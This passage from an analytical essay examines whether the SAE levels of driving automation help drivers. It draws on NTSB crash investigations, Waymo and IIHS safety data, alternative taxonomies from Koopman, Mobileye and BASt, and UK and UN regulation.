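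A Tesla Model X driver died after a crash in Mountain View, California, on the morning of March 23, 2018. The car was travelling south on a highway with Autopilot on. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reports that it moved left into the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit and hit the crash barrier there. According to Cars.com's *NTSB Reports Tesla Model X Accelerated Into Barrier in Fatal Crash*, the car had sped up from 62 to about 71 mph, and nobody braked or steered away.

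The NTSB found that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that the driver didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers contributed to the crash.

In 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her and discarding her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

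The test driver had been looking at her phone and began to steer only an instant before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and poor supervision of its test drivers among the contributing factors. If Uber intended the system to work without a driver, the car counted as Level 4 under J3016's rule for prototypes.

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a freeway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, switched on. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 12 seconds but was looking mostly at the navigation screen.

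BlueCruise had warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash to watch the road. He then kept glancing up, and any glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset the system's five-second timer. In the last five seconds, he looked mainly at the screen, but the system classified him as attentive.

This case is a good test of mode confusion because BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a mode that requires hands on the wheel. Earlier in the trip, the car switched twice from hands-free to hands-on mode and alerted the driver. Both times, he had his hands on the wheel within two seconds. He had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown that he understood the system. The NTSB concluded that he was distracted and relied too much on the system.

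Ford's adaptive cruise control may slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, but only below 65 mph. Ford chose this limit to avoid sudden braking for bridges and signs, but the owner's manual didn't mention it. This amounts to a hidden mode, since the car responds differently to the same obstacle depending on its speed, and the driver has no way of knowing that. If the driver expected the car to brake for stopped traffic, he was wrong about what the system would do in its current state, which is a form of mode confusion. The investigators never established what he expected.

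**Philadelphia, 2024.** Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped car at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The crash killed two men, one of whom had stopped to help the other. The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the state's legal limit of 0.08. She appeared to be holding a phone in front of her, in line with the road, so the gaze-tracking camera registered her as looking ahead.

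Impairment and distraction were the main causes. The NTSB also blamed the driver's speed, and Ford for letting the system drive that fast in a work zone. According to KTVZ, Ford replied that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This does not contradict the NTSB's criticism, which was about Ford's design choices.

In all four crashes, the automation failed to deal with a hazard and the person supervising it wasn't paying attention. None of the crashes followed a request to intervene, and investigators didn't name mode confusion as the cause of any of them.

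Four crashes can't show how common each cause is, especially since the NTSB investigates only a small number of serious crashes. Mode confusion is also harder to detect than phone use. In NHTSA's review of Autopilot, however, no crash that followed an accidental steering override was fatal. The record so far suggests that poor supervision kills more people than mode confusion does. This still supports the critics' case against Level 2, but it puts more emphasis on whether drivers are paying attention than on whether they know which mode is on.

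It also suggests automatic emergency braking as a remedy, which is a Level 0 feature and so doesn't involve changing levels. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to brake automatically for a stationary vehicle and avoid hitting it at up to 62 mph, even at night. At higher speeds they must at least start braking. The NTSB calculated that a car that could just stop in time from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at 74 mph. That reduction in speed would cut the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

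### The gap at Level 3

Safety might dip most at Level 3, because the user is allowed to stop watching but must still be ready to take over. Almost no public data exist to test this. IIHS describes Level 3 vehicles as "very rare", and the few that manufacturers have sold mostly worked at low speeds.

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes at Levels 3 to 5, but not how many miles the cars have driven. Without the mileage, a short list of crashes could mean either a safe system or one that hardly anyone uses.

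Waymo estimates that human drivers on city streets have 0.21 crashes per million miles in which someone is seriously injured or killed. By the rule of three, a Level 3 fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than that of human drivers. On freeways, where people crash less often per mile, it would have to drive farther.

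### Waymo's record at Level 4

Waymo's cars have no one in the driver's seat, and the company publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
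|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The comparison addresses several problems with raw crash rates. It counts crashed vehicles for both Waymo and human drivers, leaves out freeways and includes crashes that were someone else's fault. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

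Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and show the same 82% reduction. A car with no driver also has one fewer person to injure, which could lower its injury rate, but this doesn't affect the airbag figures because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

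The advantage varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes include those in which another driver hits the Waymo from behind, which better automation can do less to prevent.

The latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison, published in 2025 by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The advantage has held up as the fleet has driven almost five times as far.

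Waymo has an interest in the result, so the IIHS study of July 2026 is valuable as an outside check. Its researchers used their own test of which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all such crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

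The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but researchers can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Researchers can, however, compare Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars. According to Waymo's summary of a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. They had 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages, so old cars without modern safety features explain very little of the gap.

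The data are limited because the cities have little snow and Waymo says it has too few miles to report separately on deaths or on freeways.

### Does one fleet settle the matter?

The strongest evidence against the critics is the record of Waymo, a Level 4 system with the best-documented safety record in automated driving. Someone who assumed that Level 4 was safer than Level 2 would, on present evidence, be right about Waymo. Critics who say that the level gives no information about safety have to explain why the best results come from a system so near the top of the scale.

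Critics can reply that Waymo's record isn't evidence about the levels in between. A buyer who moves from adaptive cruise control to a Level 2 feature has to supervise the system, and the IIHS results offer no good evidence that the change makes trips safer. Waymo's success also fits the critics' explanation of the danger, because its cars don't rely on a passenger to notice a hazard or take over.

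The record also covers only Waymo, not Level 4 services in general. IIHS counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police that involved Cruise, another robotaxi company, and 10 that involved Amazon's Zoox. Neither company published its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. A new Level 4 service could be much better or worse than Waymo's, and we couldn't tell which from its level.

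The 82% figure also covers only city streets. A Waymo car is at Level 4 on freeways too, but Waymo hasn't yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison, and passengers can't tell from the level whether the cars are as safe there.

The critics can still argue that risk need not fall with every level, but they haven't shown that the middle levels are more dangerous than manual driving. To show that, researchers would need to know when drivers had Level 2 switched on, compare crashes during those periods with crashes in manual driving on the same roads, and have data from far more miles at Level 3.

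## What could replace the levels, and does it work better?

Crash records can't yet show how dangerous the middle levels are, but a driver whose car has several features still has to know what to do in each mode. Critics have proposed other categories that they hope will make this clearer. Most of these critics would keep J3016 for engineers and use the new categories with the public.

### Responsibility, attention and roles

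Koopman starts from who keeps the car safe. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, describes four modes for ordinary use and a fifth for testing:

| Mode | Who drives | Who is responsible for safe driving | Who handles other safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Person, with help | Person | Person |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Person | Person |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Person |
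| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained safety driver | Trained safety driver |

The last column covers work that J3016 leaves out, such as buckling children in, securing cargo and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. A shuttle that drives itself but needs a conductor to look after passengers is automated, while a delivery vehicle with nobody on board has to be autonomous.

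The road testing mode removes one of J3016's oddest results, that a prototype counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile. Koopman would probably also put a car that turns at intersections under its owner's supervision in this mode, because he thinks ordinary drivers can't supervise such manoeuvres safely. His scheme therefore includes judgements about safety, which SAE International deliberately keeps out of J3016.

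He also links each mode to legal liability. In supervised mode, the driver is liable for a crash unless the car did something dangerous that a reasonable driver couldn't have corrected. In automated mode, the driver isn't liable for driving errors but is still responsible for things like badly loaded cargo.

Mobileye, which makes driver assistance technology, sorts systems mainly by what drivers must do with their eyes and hands. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2023), in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the company's four categories:

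- **Eyes-on/hands-on:** the person drives, with help from features such as emergency braking and lane keeping.
- **Eyes-on/hands-off:** the car drives and the person supervises.
- **Eyes-off/hands-off:** the car drives and the person may do something else.
- **No driver:** a remote operator helps if the car gets stuck.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who run the company and its technology, see no need to separate Level 3 from Level 4. J3016 allows a Level 3 car to stop in its lane if the driver doesn't respond, which they consider unsafe. They want every eyes-off car to be able to reach the shoulder by itself. The car would still need a qualified driver in the seat, but only to handle problems that arise once it has stopped, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

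They also criticise traffic-jam features that work only up to 40 mph, because the driver has to take over whenever traffic speeds up. In their view, an eyes-off feature should work on freeways at up to 80 mph and handle the ramps, so that an average commute includes only one stretch of automated driving. This would mean fewer takeovers, though each one might happen at a higher speed.

Their case for hands-free supervision is weaker. They argue that it makes driving safer because people mostly fail through inattention on easy roads, while machines mostly fail in difficult conditions. This works only if the driver is watching when the machine fails, and insurance and police data on Level 2 show no clear safety benefit. Mobileye also sells a hands-free supervised system.

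BASt, the German institute whose categories SAE International largely adopted in 2014, now tells the public about three roles. Shi, in *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*, explains them:

| Role | Name of the mode | SAE levels | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Assisted | 1 and 2 | Watch the road, supervise the system and correct it immediately |
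| User | Automated | 3 | Do something else, but stay ready to respond to a request to intervene or an obvious failure |
| Passenger | Autonomous | 4 and 5 | Nothing to do with driving |

The institute also advises users on how to take over, which is more useful to a driver than a category name. It says they should look around first and switch the system off only when they understand the traffic, since United Nations rules give them at least ten seconds.

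Shi also advises against campaigns that dwell on misuse. People who hear that many drivers treat Level 2 cars as self-driving may conclude that this is normal, so she would tell them what to do instead. She bases this on research into other behaviour, including texting at the wheel, and doesn't report testing it on driving automation.

### One car under four schemes

Suppose a car has two automated features. Its highway assistance steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with their hands on the wheel. Its traffic-jam feature works on freeways at up to 40 mph and lets the driver read. If the driver ignores a request to intervene, the car stops in its lane.

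| Scheme | Highway assistance | Traffic-jam feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAE levels | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Koopman | Supervised | Supervised, unless the car can keep itself safe without the driver |
| Mobileye | Eyes-on/hands-on | Fails the eyes-off requirement, because it stops in its lane |
| BASt | Driver | User |

The schemes lead to the same advice about the highway assistance but conflicting advice about the traffic jam. A driver who follows BASt's advice may read in the jam, but one who learns that the feature is "supervised" has to keep watching, because Koopman defines that mode as "eyes on road".

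Koopman classifies Level 3 this way because a driver may have to step in without any alert. This is true when the vehicle has an evident failure, but J3016 doesn't require the user to watch the road for such failures. His classification is a reasonable warning about cars that meet only the minimum for Level 3, but it would be too strict for a car that reliably makes itself safe when the driver does nothing.

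If the carmaker now lets drivers take their hands off the wheel during highway assistance, only Mobileye's category changes, to eyes-on/hands-off. The SAE level, Koopman's mode and BASt's role all stay the same, because the driver still has to supervise. Mobileye's scheme is useful to drivers here because they can't tell from a Level 2 label whether they may let go.

If the carmaker instead redesigns the traffic-jam feature so that it never needs the driver and can always reach the shoulder, its classification changes in all four schemes, to Level 4, Koopman's "automated", Mobileye's eyes-off/hands-off and BASt's "autonomous". The schemes therefore differ most over cars that drive themselves but still need someone to take over when they can't continue.

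*A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) describes a still simpler scheme, from the driving software company Zenseact, that separates only supervised from unsupervised functions. That would tell the driver of this car whether to watch the road, which is the most urgent question. It wouldn't tell someone using an unsupervised feature whether they could fall asleep.

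### Two scales instead of one

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to putting automation on a single scale. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a scale from human control to automation wrongly implies that more of one means less of the other. He treats them as separate scales and uses devices that give pain medication to hospital patients as an example:

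| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little patient control** | A drip delivers a fixed dose | A machine chooses doses from sensor readings |
| **Much patient control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for more, with a lockout between doses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine works out a suitable dose and prevents an overdose |

He considers the bottom-right design the best of the four. A hospital that thought in terms of a single scale might overlook this design, because it would expect more automation to mean less control for the patient.

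In Shneiderman's chart of cars, those from 1980 have modest automation and a lot of human control, while the self-driving cars of 2020 have a lot of automation and too little human control. He wants cars in 2040 to have plenty of both. But he puts airbags and anti-lock brakes high on automation and low on human control, because they have to act too fast for anyone to intervene.

Shneiderman's criticism of J3016 is only partly fair. If the car is steering, the driver isn't, so for a single task there is a trade-off between automation and human control. But Shneiderman uses "control" more broadly, to include whether people understand what the machine is doing and can direct or stop it. The traffic-jam feature in the example could score high or low on this, depending on how clearly it shows what it will do next and how easily the driver can change that.

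That makes the two scales useful to designers but hard to use for classification. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they do, two people could put the same car in different places on his chart.

Shneiderman quotes an earlier criticism of using a single scale. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, called levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. The board was concerned with military systems, where planners might treat each level as the next target.

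Kim, Anthis and Sebo make a similar complaint about robotics in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. They write that researchers rarely discuss a robot's autonomy as more than how much it operates without human intervention, which misses much of the variety in what robots do.

### A test of new names

A scheme designed for drivers should at least be easier for them to understand. *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports a test of this from July 2018. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports, wrote six categories in plainer language and compared them with the SAE levels.

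They surveyed 292 experienced drivers online, whom they had recruited mainly through MIT websites. The average age was over 60. Of these drivers, 111 saw SAE International's names and definitions and 181 saw the new ones. For each category, participants read the definition and ticked the tasks they would have to perform themselves:

- braking and accelerating
- steering
- monitoring the environment
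- responding in an emergency

They got a point for each task they correctly ticked or left blank, so the maximum was four. Someone ticking at random would average two.

| New term | Average score | SAE counterpart | Which did people understand better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention Technology | 3.05 | Level 0, No Driving Automation | SAE (*p* = 0.01) |
| Assisted Driving | 3.52 | Level 1, Driver Assistance | New (*p* < 0.01) |
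| Supervised Driving | 2.65 | Level 2, Partial Driving Automation | No significant difference |
| Self-Driving Test Vehicle | 2.53 | Level 3, Conditional Driving Automation | New (*p* = 0.03) |
| Conditional Self-Driving | 1.62 | Level 4, High Driving Automation | SAE (*p* < 0.001) |
| Driverless | 3.06 | Level 5, Full Driving Automation | No significant difference |

The new terms did significantly better in two of the six comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other two. That is a poor result, especially since the comparison favoured the new terms. Seppelt and colleagues had tried three sets of new names and generally used the best-scoring name for each category. Correcting for six comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, leaving the new terms significantly better in one comparison and significantly worse in one.

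The win over Level 3 also means little, because the definitions describe different things. A professional supervises a self-driving test vehicle, while a Level 3 user is allowed to stop supervising.

The score of 1.62 is worse than guessing, so people must have made a consistent mistake or read the question differently from the researchers. The definition described technology that does all the driving in limited conditions, "e.g., highway only", so the right answer was that the person performs none of the four tasks. But someone picturing a whole journey could sensibly have ticked steering and braking, since they would have to drive everywhere else. People confuse a feature with a car in the same way when they talk about "a Level 3 car".

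There is also some doubt about the maximum score. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018), reports the same averages but describes a maximum of five points. A five-point maximum wouldn't change which terms did better, but it would make people's understanding look worse.

People did best at the extremes of the scale with either set of terms. Seppelt and colleagues therefore suggested two categories, "driving" and "riding". In the earlier version, they also say that J3016 splits up tasks that depend on each other, such as steering and watching the road.

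They didn't test the two-word version. Their definition of "driving" covers technology that needs a driver in the driver's seat, so the word would apply to both highway assistance and the traffic-jam feature, and the driver still wouldn't know when they could read.

In the 2020 study, 247 people rated driving functions, and their ratings fell into three groups. This gives some support to a scheme with fewer categories, but the researchers didn't test whether people understand three roles, such as BASt's, better than six levels.

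### Where the law draws its lines

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes its main distinction by whether anyone has to monitor the driving. To pass its "self-driving test", a vehicle must have a feature designed to control it without a person watching the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. It must also be able to drive that way safely and legally. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* describes two kinds of feature:

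- **User in charge:** a person may have to drive for at least part of the journey.
- **No user in charge:** the vehicle can drive itself for the whole journey.

Mondaq compares the first to Level 3 and the second to Levels 4 and 5, but the match is loose. For example, a car with a Level 4 freeway feature needs a user in charge for any journey where someone has to drive it through town.

The bigger difference from J3016 is that authorisation depends on safety. Manufacturers assign SAE levels themselves, but the government authorises a feature as self-driving in Great Britain only if it is satisfied that the vehicle drives safely. The example car's traffic-jam feature might pass, but its highway assistance could not, however well it drove, because the driver has to monitor it.

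In late 2026 this system is still incomplete. The government has drafted ten safety principles, based on the standard of a "careful and competent human driver", but Parliament has yet to approve them. The remaining consultation on the wider framework is due around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. In April the government also laid regulations for a separate permit scheme covering passenger services (Department for Transport, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026).

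Self-driving taxis began carrying passengers in London in September 2026, with a safety driver at the wheel. If their developer intends the system to work without a driver, J3016 could classify them as Level 4. British law treats them differently. A 2018 act makes insurers pay for crashes that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, without anyone having to prove negligence. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that the act probably doesn't apply to the London taxis, because a person has to monitor them.

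From January 7, 2027, companies in Great Britain may use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" to market a vehicle only if the government has authorised it as automated. Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) lists eight such terms and says that offenders could face up to two years in prison. "Autopilot" isn't among them, though the government may add to the list. The rules protect buyers from some misleading names, but they don't help a driver who has forgotten which feature is on.

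The United Nations has separate regulations for assisted and automated driving. Regulation 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while the person remains the driver. Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching the road. It sets detailed requirements for what the industry calls Level 3 without mentioning the SAE levels.

Tesla adapted its marketing to European regulators in November 2026 by renaming Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where it is seeking wider approval. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that Germany's transport minister had called the old name misleading, and that new amendments to Regulation 171 could help Tesla win approval. The new name describes the driver's role much better and matches BASt's term for this kind of driving.

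Other authorities do use the levels. The US crash-reporting order has different rules for Level 2 and for Levels 3 to 5, and China's industry ministry has approved cars as Level 3 models. For these purposes, regulators can use the numbers instead of inventing and explaining new terms.

### Should Level 2+ be official?

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 creates a problem for regulators. A company can build a car that handles almost an entire trip, but keep it at Level 2 by requiring the driver to supervise, and so avoid the stricter rules for automated driving. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman proposes a way to close this loophole.

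He would define Level 2+ as a Level 2 feature that can also change roads at an intersection or interchange. A feature that only follows one freeway and changes lanes would remain Level 2, but one that takes an exit would be Level 2+. Lawmakers would then regulate Level 2+ together with Level 3.

The two give the driver different duties, but Koopman groups them because he expects drivers to stop paying attention in both. He therefore thinks the car should keep itself safe until the driver is ready, which might take 10 or 30 seconds, or longer.

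An advantage of the proposal is that regulators can easily check whether a car makes turns, while its designers' intentions are harder to establish. But the proposal would leave out hands-free systems that stay on one freeway, where drivers can also stop paying attention, as in the fatal BlueCruise crashes. Regulators would still need good rules on driver monitoring for ordinary Level 2 systems.

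The proposal is also surprising coming from Koopman, who wrote in 2022 that no government should put the SAE levels into its safety regulations. He explains that adding a category to bills already under discussion is the quickest way to improve oversight, and he still offers his own modes to anyone who wants to drop the levels.

### The case for keeping the levels

Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, argues for amending J3016 rather than replacing it. He accepts several criticisms of the standard, including that it doesn't settle what should happen when a Level 3 user fails to respond. But he calls the levels "a very solid basis" and notes that more and more legal frameworks use them.

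He mainly suggests making the person's role clearer. At Levels 1 and 2 the system assists the driver, at Level 3 the driver assists the system, and at Levels 4 and 5 the person is a passenger. This is close to BASt's scheme and doesn't require changing the levels. But he would have the person and the system share responsibility at Level 3, which could leave drivers unsure whether they may stop watching.

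The alternatives also show how useful exact definitions are, because they use the same words differently. BASt uses "automated" for Level 3, but Koopman reserves it for cars that don't need a driver to keep them safe. BASt uses "autonomous" for Levels 4 and 5, while Koopman also requires the vehicle to handle safety tasks beyond driving. Koopman's own category names vary too. Warg and colleagues list one as "autonomous operation", but his 2021 guide has separate automated and autonomous modes. If the SAE levels disappeared, engineers would need other common terms to sort out these differences.

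The simpler schemes also leave out distinctions that engineers need. Mobileye's eyes-on/hands-on category includes both emergency braking, which acts briefly, and systems that steer continuously. BASt's driver role covers both Level 1 and Level 2. An engineer deciding what must happen when a sensor fails has to know which tasks the system was performing, though a driver may not care about these differences.

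Most of the critics seem to accept this. PAVE presents Koopman's modes as a complement to the engineering use of the SAE levels, and Shi describes BASt's roles as fully compatible with J3016. Shashua called the numbered levels "good for engineers" when he introduced Mobileye's categories (Mobileye, 2023). Warg and colleagues found in 2023 that no alternative was yet as widely accepted as the SAE levels.

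SAE International could keep its definitions, and the laws that refer to them could stay in force, while carmakers and driving schools told drivers in a few words what they have to do instead of giving them a level number. The drawback is that the levels would need a reliable translation into those words, and Koopman and BASt already translate Level 3 differently.

### Can a new label prevent mode confusion?

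To avoid mode confusion, drivers have to understand what each mode does and requires of them, and know which one is active. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, take this distinction from earlier research and use it to examine how researchers measure drivers' mode awareness.

Better labels can help with the first kind of knowledge. Someone who learns that highway assistance makes them a "driver" and the traffic-jam feature makes them a "user" may be less likely to think that both let them read. But a driver who understands both roles can still fail to notice that the car has switched from one to the other. Renaming lane centring, for instance, won't help them notice that a small steering correction has turned it off.

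A label on the dashboard could help with both if it changes with the mode and the driver looks at it. Such a label is part of the car's design, so its size, position and timing matter as much as its wording. Under his own scheme, Koopman similarly wants the driver always to know which single mode the car is in, but a set of definitions can't ensure that.

Plum and Shi also explain why it would be hard to measure whether new labels work. A driver who texts at Level 2 may think the car is at Level 3, or may know it isn't and text anyway. A clearer label would probably help only in the first case. Counting texting drivers wouldn't distinguish the two cases, and Plum and Shi know of no standard method for measuring awareness of driving modes.

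In a fair test, researchers would teach one group of drivers the SAE levels and another a set of roles, then have both groups drive the same car. During the drive, they would change the mode without warning, ask the drivers which mode they were in and what they had to do, and record how they behaved. They could repeat the test with a clearer signal of the change to see whether the names or the signal made more difference. Seppelt and colleagues' survey can't show this because its participants weren't driving.

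Some safety ratings already focus on design. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) rates how well Level 2 cars help drivers use the technology appropriately. Two cars at the same level can therefore get different ratings, which gives buyers information that neither the SAE levels nor the new categories provide.

Design can also protect drivers who are wrong about which mode the car is in. Plum and Shi point out that a driver who misunderstands the system may still do the right thing if the car prompts them to. Tesla's single-pull option might help in this way by slowing the car after an accidental steering override.
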